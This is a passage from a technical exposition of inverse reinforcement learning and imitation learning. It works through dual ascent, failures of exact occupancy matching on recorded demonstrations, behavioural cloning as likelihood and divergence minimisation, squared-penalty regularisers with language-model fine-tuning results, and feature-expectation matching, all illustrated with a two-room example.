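A standard way to solve a dual problem is to fix the multipliers, minimise the Lagrangian, adjust each multiplier in proportion to the violation of its constraint, and repeat. This is dual ascent. Ho and Ermon point out that classic inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which run reinforcement learning in an inner loop, do exactly this. Gleave and Toyer write out the loop for rewards that are linear in features. With costs instead of rewards and one feature per state-action pair, it has three steps:

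1. Find the best entropy-regularised policy for the current costs by soft value iteration. This repeats the updates $Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ and $V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}$ until they settle, then plays each action with probability $e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)}$.
2. Run that policy forward through the transition probabilities to get its occupancy $\rho_\pi$.
3. Replace $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a)+\beta\,(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a))$, where $\beta$ is a step size. Costs rise where the learner goes too often and fall where it goes too rarely.

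With the expert's true occupancy, zero initial costs and $\beta=1$, the learner in the two-room example starts at $q=0.5$. Its occupancy is 0.225 too high in the right room and too low by the same amount in the left. One cost update lowers $q$ to 0.107. After 100 updates it is about 0.0023, and after 1,000 about 0.0002. It approaches the solution, the expert's policy $q=0$, but never reaches it.

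Dual ascent is efficient when the inner minimisation takes little compute, but here it is a full reinforcement learning problem. In the two rooms, a one-line formula solves it. On Ant, a control task with a simulated four-legged robot, Ho and Ermon's own method used 500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs, which they report was comparable to training the expert from its true cost. If every cost update needed an inner loop of that size, 100 updates would take 2.5 billion state-action pairs. Starting each inner loop from the previous policy would reduce that total, perhaps by a lot.

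### When exact matching is easy

Exact matching is easy when there are few states and both the dynamics and the expert's occupancy are known. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a related matching problem is generally non-convex in the policy but convex in the occupancy, with one flow equation per state. Exact matching can then be solved as a convex programme. In a gridworld with 36 states and two safety constraints, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned from the true expert occupancy with one unbounded reward weight per state. The absolute differences between the learner's occupancy and the expert's summed to about 0.000002.

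Ng and Russell's original formulation is closely related and just as manageable. The task is to find a reward that makes a given policy optimal by a wide margin, without matching occupancies. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, used this formulation to solve a gridworld with 256 states in 1.65 seconds, and the best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. They had to bound the reward, since scaling it up always widens the margin. They also had to relax the constraints for experts that switch between conflicting subgoals, because otherwise the likely answer was a reward of zero everywhere.

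Continuous spaces require additional restrictions. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) starts with the dynamics, the expert policy and its occupancy all known, but its convex programme still restricts the unknown functions to a finite-dimensional family and adds a norm constraint that acts as a regulariser.

Anyone who knows $\rho_{\pi_E}$ exactly can compute the expert's policy directly from it, without optimisation. The corollary is therefore useful mainly because it identifies the target of unregularised inverse reinforcement learning. In practice, imitation starts from recordings of the expert, often in environments with far too many states to list.

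### One constraint per state-action pair

Ant has 111 observation dimensions and 8 action dimensions. If we divide each into ten bins, there are $10^{119}$ state-action pairs, and exact matching needs a separate constraint and multiplier for each pair. For Humanoid, with 376 observation dimensions and 17 action dimensions, the count is $10^{393}$. Mountain Car has two observation dimensions and three possible actions, so the same binning gives only 300 pairs. The difficulty of handling this many constraints and multipliers therefore depends heavily on the task.

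Ho and Ermon add that so many constraints defeat the purpose of function approximation. Their policy network for Ant has roughly 22,000 parameters, too few to satisfy $10^{119}$ separate equations except by luck.

Size is probably the weakest objection. Most of those bins describe positions that no robot could reach, and an algorithm can estimate a difference in expected cost from samples without listing the pairs. The method Ho and Ermon later propose also allows a different cost at every pair, and represents the costs with a neural network to make this manageable. The other problems would remain even with unlimited computing speed.

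### Pairs missing from the sample

Ho and Ermon's Ant datasets contain between 4 and 25 trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, so the largest has about 1,250 pairs. Any pair not in the dataset has a sampled frequency of zero, so exact matching requires the learned policy never to visit it.

Some of these prohibitions are sensible, because a good expert avoids certain states. Others come only from a shortage of data. If the expert plays an action 5% of the time in some state, there is a 0.6 probability that the action won't appear in ten visits to that state. If it doesn't appear, exact matching rules it out.

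Missing states can do more damage than missing actions. Suppose that action A led to one of 100 rooms, rather than one of two, with equal probability. Ten demonstrations would reach at most ten rooms, so the constraints would forbid at least 90. An agent that always plays A, as the expert did in every recording, would spend at least 81% of its discounted time in forbidden rooms. In continuous spaces, the sample almost never contains the same state-action pair twice, and exact matching would confine the learner to the recorded pairs.

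### Actions that need an infinite cost

Even a correct zero in the expert's occupancy can require an infinite cost, as it did for B in the two rooms. The general case follows from the corollary. Suppose the expert visits a state $s$ but never plays the available action $a$ there, and some finite cost function $\tilde c$ solves the unregularised inverse problem. By the corollary, reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ returns the expert's occupancy, so the learner plays $a$ in $s$ with probability zero. But the learner plays $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-Q(s,a)}$, which is positive because finite costs give a finite $Q(s,a)$. This is a contradiction, so no such $\tilde c$ exists.

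The formula $-\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ leads to the same conclusion, since it is infinite when $\pi_E(a\mid s)=0$. The corollary therefore doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a solution $\tilde c$ exists. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the corresponding assumption explicitly in their version, which requires the reward class to contain a reward that makes the expert optimal.

The entropy term prevents any finite reward from explaining an expert that never randomises. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. With entropy, the best policy plays the better action 88% of the time. If the entropy term is replaced by a penalty of half the sum of the squared action probabilities, the best policy plays the better action every time, so a finite reward can explain such an expert.

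The problem is mild with the true occupancy. In the two-room run above, the difference in $Q$ between B and A was only about 8.4 after 1,000 updates, when $q$ was already 0.0002. The problem is more serious with recordings, because an action that the expert sometimes plays can have a sampled frequency of zero, and its cost then also grows without limit.

### Frequencies that no policy can produce

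The most basic failure is the one in the ten demonstrations, whose frequencies are not the occupancy measure of any policy. A short derivation shows that the inverse problem then has no upper bound. Write $\hat\rho$ for the sampled frequencies, and let $e(s)$ be the amount by which they miss the flow equation at state $s$:

$$e(s)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\hat\rho(s',a')-\sum_a\hat\rho(s,a).$$

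Suppose that $e(s)$ is not zero at some state, and take a shaping cost, with $\eta(s)=k\,e(s)$ for a positive number $k$:

$$c_k(s,a)=k\Big(e(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e(s')\Big).$$

Every policy satisfies the flow equations, so every policy has the same total cost under $c_k$, $k(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)e(s)$. The sampled frequencies $\hat\rho$ do not satisfy them, and their total cost is lower by $k\sum_s e(s)^2$. The objective of the inverse problem is this difference minus the largest possible entropy. The entropy term doesn't depend on $k$, so the objective grows without limit as $k$ increases.

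Shaping costs cancel in every comparison between policies, so they were harmless when the learner had the true occupancy. They no longer cancel when a policy's occupancy is compared with one that no policy could have produced.

The equations hold exactly if the environment is deterministic, every run begins in the same state and no recording is cut short, because each recorded transition was then the only possible one. With a discount factor of 0.9, cutting the runs after 20 steps leaves out 12% of the total weight, which is enough to stop the equations from holding. Random transitions have the same effect unless the sample happens to reproduce the transition probabilities exactly. Gleave and Toyer warn of this mismatch in their derivation of inverse reinforcement learning as maximum likelihood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) trace the gap between the two methods on samples to the same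 randomness.

More data does not fix this. In the two-room example, the flow equations hold only if the expert's demonstrations split evenly between the rooms. The chance of that is 25% with ten demonstrations, 8% with 100 and 2.5% with 1,000. A larger sample brings the sampled frequencies closer to the true ones but makes an exact match less likely, and a constant regulariser penalises a small mismatch as heavily as a large one.

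### The two rooms with ten demonstrations

The learner needs $q=0$ to match the ten demonstrations in the start state but $0.45(1+q)=0.54$, or $q=0.2$, to match them in the rooms, so no $q$ does both.

The objective can grow without bound. Suppose the cost function assigns a cost of $4.5k$ to playing B and a reward of $k$ to every step in the right room. A learner that always plays A is in the right room 45% of the time, so it scores $0.09k$ lower than the recordings. Playing B would get it there more often, but the cost exactly cancels the gain, so every policy has this same shortfall, which grows in proportion to $k$.

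This cost makes A and B equally attractive, so the learner plays B half the time. Small changes to the charge for B have large effects:

| Charge for B | Smallest excess cost of any policy over the recordings | Learner's $q$ as $k$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| $4k$ | $0.04k$ | tends to 1 |
| $4.5k$ | $0.09k$ | stays at 0.5 |
| $5k$ | $0.09k$ | tends to 0 |

All three choices send the objective to infinity. One stops the learner from playing B in the limit, as the expert's behaviour suggests it should, and another makes the learner play only B. The unregularised objective provides no basis for choosing between these two.

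Dual ascent would not report an error on these data. With the same starting point and step size as before, $q$ settles near 0.19 within a few updates, so someone who watched only the policy would conclude that training had converged. But the costs never settle. After 1,000 updates, the cost of B is about 19 and the cost of each step in the right room is about −4, and both keep moving away from zero at a steady rate.

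The value 0.19 is the least-squares compromise between the incompatible constraints when every cost has the same step size. If the step size were 100 times larger for the costs in the start state than for the costs in the rooms, $q$ would settle near 0.03, so the optimiser determines the policy in this case.

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, analyse almost the same situation. Their expert always takes one action, which leads to two states with equal probability. If one state appears more often in the sample, a learner that matches frequencies will sometimes take the other action to reproduce the imbalance. To correct this, they replay the expert's recorded actions many times in a simulator and match the smoothed frequencies. In the two rooms, replaying A would bring the split close to even, but rarely exactly even,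 so an unregularised objective would still have no solution. A learner that accepted a close match would do much better.

The recordings are good enough to recover the expert's policy. Dividing each sampled frequency in the start state by the state's total gives A a probability of 0.1/0.1, or 1, even though no policy could produce the full table of frequencies. The division uses only the expert's choices in that state, so the uneven split between the rooms doesn't affect it. Behavioural cloning gives the same answer.

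## Behavioural cloning and the regularisers that reproduce it

Ho and Ermon present behavioural cloning as the main alternative to inverse reinforcement learning and do not list it among their regularisers. The cloning loss is the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the expert's data, so it contains no cost function to regularise.

No regulariser has this loss as its conjugate, because a conjugate is always convex and the cloning loss is not convex in the learner's occupancy. Suppose that in some state the expert always plays the first of two actions, and the learner's occupancies of the two actions there are $x$ and $y$. The learner plays the first action with probability $x/(x+y)$, so the loss in this state is proportional to $\log(1+y/x)$. With $x$ fixed at 0.1, the logarithm is 0 at $y=0$, 0.69 at $y=0.1$ and 1.10 at $y=0.2$. If the function were convex, the middle value could be at most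 0.55, the average of the other two.

The loss depends only on the ratio of $y$ to $x$, so how often the learner visits the state does not affect it. Cloning minimises a distance between the learner's and the expert's whole trajectories, rather than between their occupancies.

### Comparing whole trajectories

A policy produces the trajectory $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ with probability $p_0(s_0)\,\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,P(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\cdots$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the expert from the learner is the expert's average of the log of the ratio between their two probabilities. Both agents act in the same environment, so the starting distribution and the transitions cancel:

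$$\log\frac{\Pr_{\pi_E}(\tau)}{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The learner cannot change the numerators, so it minimises the average by making the expert's actions as likely as possible, which is behavioural cloning. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this calculation to show that cloning minimises an f-divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions based on their ratio.

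If a run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, the same divergence equals

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho_{\pi_E}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give cloning the same form, apart from the constant in front. They write it as a divergence between the expert's and the learner's action choices, averaged over the states the expert visits.

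In the two-room example, the recorded split of four to six differs from the environment's even split, so the transition factors no longer cancel and leave a remainder of $0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.5}+0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.5}$, about 0.02. The divergence of the recordings from the learner is then $0.02-\log(1-q)$. No policy can change the 0.02, and $-\log(1-q)$ is smallest at $q=0$, the expert's policy. The same uneven split gave every policy an infinite penalty under exact matching.

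Comparing occupancies with the same divergence gives a different answer, because the occupancy version has an additional term:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E}\|\rho_\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s)\big)+\sum_s\rho_{\pi_E}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The first term on the right compares how often the two agents visit each state. Cloning keeps only the second term. On the ten demonstrations, the full expression is smallest at $q=0.08$, because occasionally playing B brings the learner's time in the right room closer to the recorded time.

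Even without the state term, a clone with a small trajectory divergence from the expert visits nearly the same states. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between two agents' trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between their state-action distributions. This holds because a trajectory records every state-action pair the agent visited, and discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. With the true expert and $q=0.2$, the trajectory divergence is 0.223 and the occupancy divergence is 0.041.

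The trajectory divergence is the average divergence per decision multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. When runs are long, a small error per decision therefore guarantees less about where the learner goes.

### Where the two comparisons part

If the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly and can represent it, both divergences are zero only at that policy (ignoring states that the expert never visits). The choice between them matters when data are limited or when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy.

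Ke and colleagues give an example of the second kind. A racing driver sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. A learner whose steering follows a bell curve of fixed width cannot reproduce both, and cloning makes it aim between them, into the obstacle. The Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite if the learner never does something the expert does, but it has no comparable penalty for actions the expert never takes. Ke and colleagues recommend reversing the direction of the divergence, which makes the learner settle on one side.

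Adversarial imitation methods, which train a cost to tell the learner from the expert, often beat cloning when demonstrations are scarce. They differ from cloning in comparing state visits and in the direction of their divergence. To separate these two differences, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a method that compares occupancies but keeps cloning's direction. From experiments on simulated control tasks, they conclude that matching state visits contributes most to the advantage. This is good evidence about those tasks, but the conclusion need not hold elsewhere. In the two-room example, matching state visits leads the learner to play B.

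### Allowing only costs that come from a policy

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in their 2026 paper that cloning is also a case of the game between cost and policy, with an unusual class of costs. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of policies that the learner could adopt. The cost player may use only functions of the form

$$c(s,a)=-\log p(a\mid s),\qquad p\in\mathcal{P}.$$

The regulariser is the indicator of this class. (They state the result for the rewards $\beta\log p$, where $\beta$ is the weight on entropy. Here $\beta=1$.)

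As in the discussion of exact matching, the best policy for such a cost is $p$ itself, with $Q(s,a)=-\log p(a\mid s)$. The value of every state is then

$$V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}=-\log\sum_a p(a\mid s)=-\log 1=0.$$

The inverse problem maximises the lowest entropy-regularised cost that any policy can achieve, minus the expert's cost. The first part is zero for every cost in the class. What remains is

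$$\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

which is maximum likelihood, the cloning objective. Nothing in the argument requires the expert's true occupancy, so it also holds when the expectation is an average over recordings, even if the transitions are random. With a discount, the same result holds except that later actions count for less in the likelihood.

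This is why cloning ignores the uneven split between the two rooms. Each room has only one action, which every policy plays with probability 1. Since $-\log 1=0$, every cost function in the class is zero in both rooms and can't penalise or reward time spent in the right one. The cost player can only vary the costs of A and B, and since B never appears in the recordings, it makes the cost of B as high as it can. If every policy in $\mathcal{P}$ has to play each action with probability at least 0.01, the learner ends up with $q=0.01$. Without a minimum, $q$ tends to zero and the cost of B grows without limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude infinite costs by assuming that the log-probabilities are bounded.

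The class is not convex, so Proposition 3.2 does not apply to it. For example, suppose two policies play a pair of actions with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average of their costs is $-\log 0.3$ for each action. No policy has this cost, because it would have to play each action with probability 0.3, and these probabilities do not add up to one. Under the average cost, the state has a value of $-\log 0.6$, about 0.51, so the learner incurs a cost for being there whatever it does. Enlarging the class to make it convex would therefore let the cost player penalise visits to particular states, which would again give the learner an incentive to match state visits.

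In practice, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of policies that the policy network can represent. Its design therefore determines which costs the other player may use, although someone who trains a clone never writes down a cost.

### The effect of random transitions

The equivalence above relies on a special class of costs. For any other class, we can fit a cost to the expert's recordings in two ways. We can solve the usual inverse problem, or we can find the best entropy-regularised policy $\pi_c$ for each cost $c$ and choose the cost whose policy makes the expert's actions most likely. The second method is behavioural cloning restricted to policies that are optimal, with entropy regularisation, for some cost in the class.

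Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the two by breaking a trajectory's total cost into parts. The best policy satisfies $-\log\pi_c(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and $Q$ is the immediate cost plus the discounted average value of the next state. So at each step,

$$-\log\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)=c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t]-V(s_t).$$

Now add up these equations along a recorded trajectory, weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. If each recorded next state had exactly the average value, the $V$ terms from neighbouring steps would cancel and leave only $V(s_0)$. In general, they leave a remainder:

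$$-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)=\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0)\Big)-\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t]\Big).$$

The left side is the cloning loss. The first bracket on the right is the loss for the inverse problem with a fixed starting state. The last sum measures the expert's luck. Each term is the value of the state the expert reached minus the average value of the states it could have reached with the same action.

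The luck terms average to zero over infinitely many runs, so the two methods are equivalent given perfect knowledge of the expert. If the transitions are deterministic, each action can lead to only one state and every luck term is zero, so the methods also agree on any finite sample. A random starting state adds one more luck term. With random transitions and a finite sample, the methods can disagree.

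In the two rooms, suppose the only permitted costs charge $k$ for each step in the right room. Going there costs $9k$ in total, so A has an expected cost of $4.5k$ and B costs $9k$. The best policy plays B with probability $q=1/(1+e^{4.5k})$. The expert reached the right room in six of the ten recordings, so its average recorded cost is $5.4k$, which is $0.9k$ more than A costs on average. The two losses are:

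| Method | Loss | Best $k$ | Learner's $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the expert's actions | $\log(1+e^{-4.5k})$ | grows without limit | tends to 0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | $\log(1+e^{-4.5k})+0.9k$ | about 0.31 | 0.2 |

The two rows use the same costs and data and differ only in the luck term, $0.9k$. This term makes a high cost for the right room look inconsistent with how often the expert went there. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore selects a low cost, and its learner plays B at the recorded frequency.

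The likelihood is harder to optimise, however, which is a reason not to use it whenever transitions are random. The loss for the inverse problem is always convex in the cost, but the likelihood loss need not be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a two-step problem that has two states and two actions. On a single recorded trajectory, the likelihood loss is 1.29 at one setting of the two reward parameters, 1.48 at another, and 1.64 halfway between them. An optimiser that only moves downhill could get stuck on the wrong side of such a ridge. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for random transitions can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical.

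If computing time is not a concern, they suggest choosing between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning based on whether the expert's policy or reward is easier to describe. A driver who always takes the quickest route has a simple reward, but the policy needs an entry for every junction and destination. An expert who follows a few fixed habits may have a simple policy that no reward in the chosen class explains.

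### Cloning with a squared penalty

Another connection starts from the squared penalty weighted by expert data, $\psi(c)=\alpha\sum\rho_{\pi_E}c^2$. Garg and colleagues simplify the game by searching over $Q$ instead of the cost. Each $Q$ determines the values $V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}$, the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)}$ and the cost $c(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. There is no longer an inner reinforcement learning problem to solve, because the best policy for each $Q$ has a formula. The objective becomes

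$$\max_Q\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)]-\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\big(c(s,a)+\alpha\,c(s,a)^2\big).$$

The first term depends on starting states, and everything else depends on pairs that the expert visits. For the occupancy measure of any policy, the flow equations imply that

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)]=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\big(V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big).$$

Using the expert's occupancy here puts the whole objective in terms of expert data. The terms with $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ outside the square then cancel, and $V(s)-Q(s,a)$ is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

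$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\big(V(s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

The first part is the cloning loss. The second is the squared cost, written as a temporal-difference error, which is the mismatch between the value of one state and the value of the next. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) derives this form to show that setting the weight of the squared term to zero leaves pure cloning. Adding such a penalty is an older idea. Garg and colleagues cite a regularised form of cloning that Piot, Geist and Pietquin proposed in 2014.

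In the one-state problem, this loss has the same solutions as before for every positive $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$, the learner matches the expert exactly.

At $\alpha=0$ the regulariser is constant, and cloning easily solves the ten demonstrations, even though exact matching, which also uses a constant regulariser, has no solution on them. The difference comes from replacing the starting states with expert data. This replacement is exact for a true occupancy measure, but recorded frequencies generally violate the flow equations. On recordings, it therefore removes the term $\sum_s e(s)V(s)$ from the objective, where $e(s)$ is the amount by which the recorded frequencies violate the flow equation at $s$. This term is the luck term averaged over the recordings, and it allowed the unregularised objective to grow without limit.

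Garg and colleagues made the replacement because they found that the original version overfitted when the learner had no access to the environment. The two-room example suggests one cause of such overfitting. With the replacement, the learner can set the value of both rooms to zero, which makes the squared term vanish for every recorded pair, whatever $q$ is. Only the cloning loss then determines $q$, so $q=0$ for every $\alpha$.

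### Experiments with language models

This loss suits text generation well. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Adding a token has only one possible result, so the transitions are deterministic. Standard supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next token of example texts, is behavioural cloning.

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. These models are now old and small, so the results are mainly useful as a comparison of two losses on the same data. Adding the same constant to all of a language model's outputs in a state doesn't change the probabilities the softmax produces. Cloning therefore doesn't determine that constant, while the squared term ties it to the value of the text so far. The team treated the existing outputs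 as $Q$ and, after a short warm-up with pure cloning, continued training.

With T5, the squared term gave small improvements on XSUM, a news summarisation task, and clearer ones on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. It had a larger effect on diversity, making a model's answers less similar to each other. Adding an entropy bonus to cloning also increased diversity, but reduced performance more. On small subsets of XSUM, cloned models got worse as training continued, while models trained with the squared term did not.

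The most detailed scores are for PaLM 2 on WMT22, an English-to-German translation task. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, and higher is better.

| Weight of the squared term | BLEU, development set | BLEU, test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cloning) | 26.9 | 32.3 |
| 0.05 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| 0.1 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| 0.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 35.7 |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 33.7 |

A weight of 0.05 gives most of the improvement, and larger weights make little consistent difference. The scores have no error bars, so the ranking among the non-zero weights may be noise, but every non-zero weight the team tried beat cloning on both sets.

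The extra computation was modest. An update of the smallest T5 model took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for cloning and 451 for an adversarial method, although the batches were not all the same size. For the largest T5 model, the times were 1,355, 1,031 and 1,410 milliseconds respectively. The adversarial method also needed the model to generate new text at each step, and the team found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

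The squared term also made the implied rewards more informative. In a variant that also trains on some of the model's own outputs, the rank correlation between a text's total implied reward and its task score was 0.64 for summaries of online posts, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for GSM8k, compared with roughly zero for cloning on all three. The team suggests that the correlation is lower for GSM8k because the score depends only on the final number, so most of the text doesn't affect it.

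### States that no demonstration covers

The two rooms favour cloning because the recordings show what the expert does in the only state where there is a choice. Swamy and colleagues give an example with the opposite result. The expert always plays the same action, "green", which sends it to a random state in a row of $n$ states. With few demonstrations, some of these states never appear in the data. The data give cloning no information about what to do there, but matching frequencies favours green, since green may lead back to a state that the expert visited.

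For example, suppose the row has ten states, the first state is random, and the other action, "red", leads to a pit with no way out. The recordings cover eight of the states evenly. The cloning loss doesn't depend on what the learner does in the other two, so suppose it tosses a coin to choose its action there. It then has a one-in-ten chance of falling into the pit at each step, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it spends 47% of its discounted time there.

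A matching learner cannot avoid the two missing states either, because green leads to them a fifth of the time. Exact matching is therefore impossible, but a finite penalty still favours green. If the learner plays green everywhere, the absolute differences between its occupancy and the recorded frequencies sum to 0.4. If it chooses red or green with equal probability in the missing states, the sum is 1.16, mostly because of the time it spends in the pit. The learner can make this comparison only with information about where red leads, which the recordings do not contain.

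*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) argues that a cloned policy cannot learn how to recover from such states. This is strictly true only if the learner treats each state separately. A neural network might play green in a missing state because that state resembles the recorded ones, but the cloning loss does not guarantee this.

When the learner trains only on recordings, the loss gives no direct guidance about the two missing states, even with the squared term, because it includes only recorded states and the states that followed them. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a similar situation in a small simulated problem where the agent executed the wrong action 10% of the time and the demonstrations contained no mistakes. When the agent could return to its path after a mistake, adding its own experience to the training data raised the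 success rate by more than 11%. When it could not return, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error. They use this to explain why new samples from the model improved task performance so little in their language experiments, where a model usually cannot delete a wrong token and return to the expert's text.

Someone with a new task may not know whether it is a problem that is bad for cloning or one that is bad for frequency matching. Swamy and colleagues show that training a learner of each type and keeping the better one is not enough. If a coin toss decides which kind of problem the learner faces, both methods have a constant probability of doing badly. Their replay method handles both kinds because it uses simulated runs only along paths where the expert's actions are well known and keeps the raw recordings for the rest, so the objective still favours returning to familiar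 states.

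## Costs limited to combinations of chosen features

Exact matching fails on recordings because it compares the learner with the expert at every state-action pair separately. An older approach compares only their averages on a few chosen features. For example, a car can be in millions of distinct situations, but its designer may believe that the cost of driving depends only on features such as speed and the distance to the next car. The learner then has to match only the expert's averages on those features.

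The designer chooses $k$ features $f_1,\dots,f_k$, each of which assigns a number to every state-action pair. The permitted costs are the combinations $c=\sum_i w_if_i$ whose weights lie in some bounded convex set. Call this class $\mathcal{C}$ and let $\psi$ be its indicator, whose conjugate is the largest excess cost that any member of the class assigns to the learner. The objective in Proposition 3.2 becomes

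$$\min_\pi\;-H(\pi)+\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

Without the entropy term, this is apprenticeship learning, the search for a policy that does at least as well as the expert on every cost in a chosen class. If the maximum is zero or less, the learner has found such a policy. Ho and Ermon recover two older algorithms this way, each from a different set of weights. Both convex sets are also closed and bounded, so some cost always attains the maximum, and no cost can grow without limit the way the cost of B did under exact matching.

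### Weights in a ball

Let $\phi(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)f(s,a)$ be the vector of a policy's average feature values, and let $\Delta=\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi_E)$. Under the weights $w$, the learner's excess cost is $w\cdot\Delta$. Abbeel and Ng allow every $w$ of Euclidean length at most 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot\Delta\le\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\le\|\Delta\|$, and the weights $w=\Delta/\|\Delta\|$ reach this limit. Therefore

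$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})=\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi_E)\|_2.$$

The learner minimises the Euclidean distance between its average features and the expert's, which is why this method has the name feature expectation matching.

With one feature that is 1 in the right room and 0 elsewhere, the learner's average in the two-room example is $0.45(1+q)$ and the recorded average is 0.54. The distance between them is $|0.45q-0.09|$, which is zero at $q=0.2$, so the learner copies the sampling error in full.

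The entropy term does not change this answer. Raising $q$ above 0.2 improves the entropy term at an initial rate of $0.1\log 4$, about 0.14, but worsens the distance at a rate of 0.45. The distance has a kink at zero, so the learner stays at 0.2 unless the limit on the weight is below 0.31. With a limit of 0.1, $q$ rises to 0.39. A squared distance would be flat near zero, so $q$ would rise slightly above 0.2 even without a lower limit.

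Suppose the feature is instead 1 in the start state, whichever action the agent plays. Every policy spends 0.1 of its discounted time there, as do the recordings, so the distance is zero for all $q$. Entropy alone then determines the policy, which gives $q=0.5$ however many demonstrations there are.

A feature that is 1 for playing B gives a third answer, $q=0$ without entropy, because its recorded average is 0. If the learner knows the expert's true occupancy, this feature and the right-room feature work equally well, since each distance is then zero only at $q=0$. They differ on recordings because the uneven split affects only the right-room average. Using both features gives $q=0.19$, as under dual ascent, and the features' units affect the result as step sizes did there. Multiplying the B feature by ten lowers $q$ to 0.03.

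### Weights on a simplex

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. The excess cost is then a weighted average of the excesses on the separate features. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the maximum puts all the weight on one feature:

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})=\max_i\;\big(\phi_i(\pi)-\phi_i(\pi_E)\big).$$

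Non-negative weights assume that increasing a feature never lowers the cost. If this is correct, the learner can beat the expert. Suppose the expert in the two-room example tosses a coin to choose between A and B, and the designer knows that time in the right room is costly. The expert spends 67.5% of its discounted time in that room. With weights in a ball, the learner copies this by playing $q=0.5$. With a simplex and this single feature, the only permitted cost is time in the right room, so without entropy the learner always plays A and reduces that share to 45%. If the designer has the sign wrong, the learner does worse than the expert by the same margin.

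Syed and Schapire describe the drawback of matching as a two-sided guarantee, under which the learner can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. The minimum of their own objective is never above zero, because the learner can always copy the expert, and it is negative if some policy improves on the expert in every feature.

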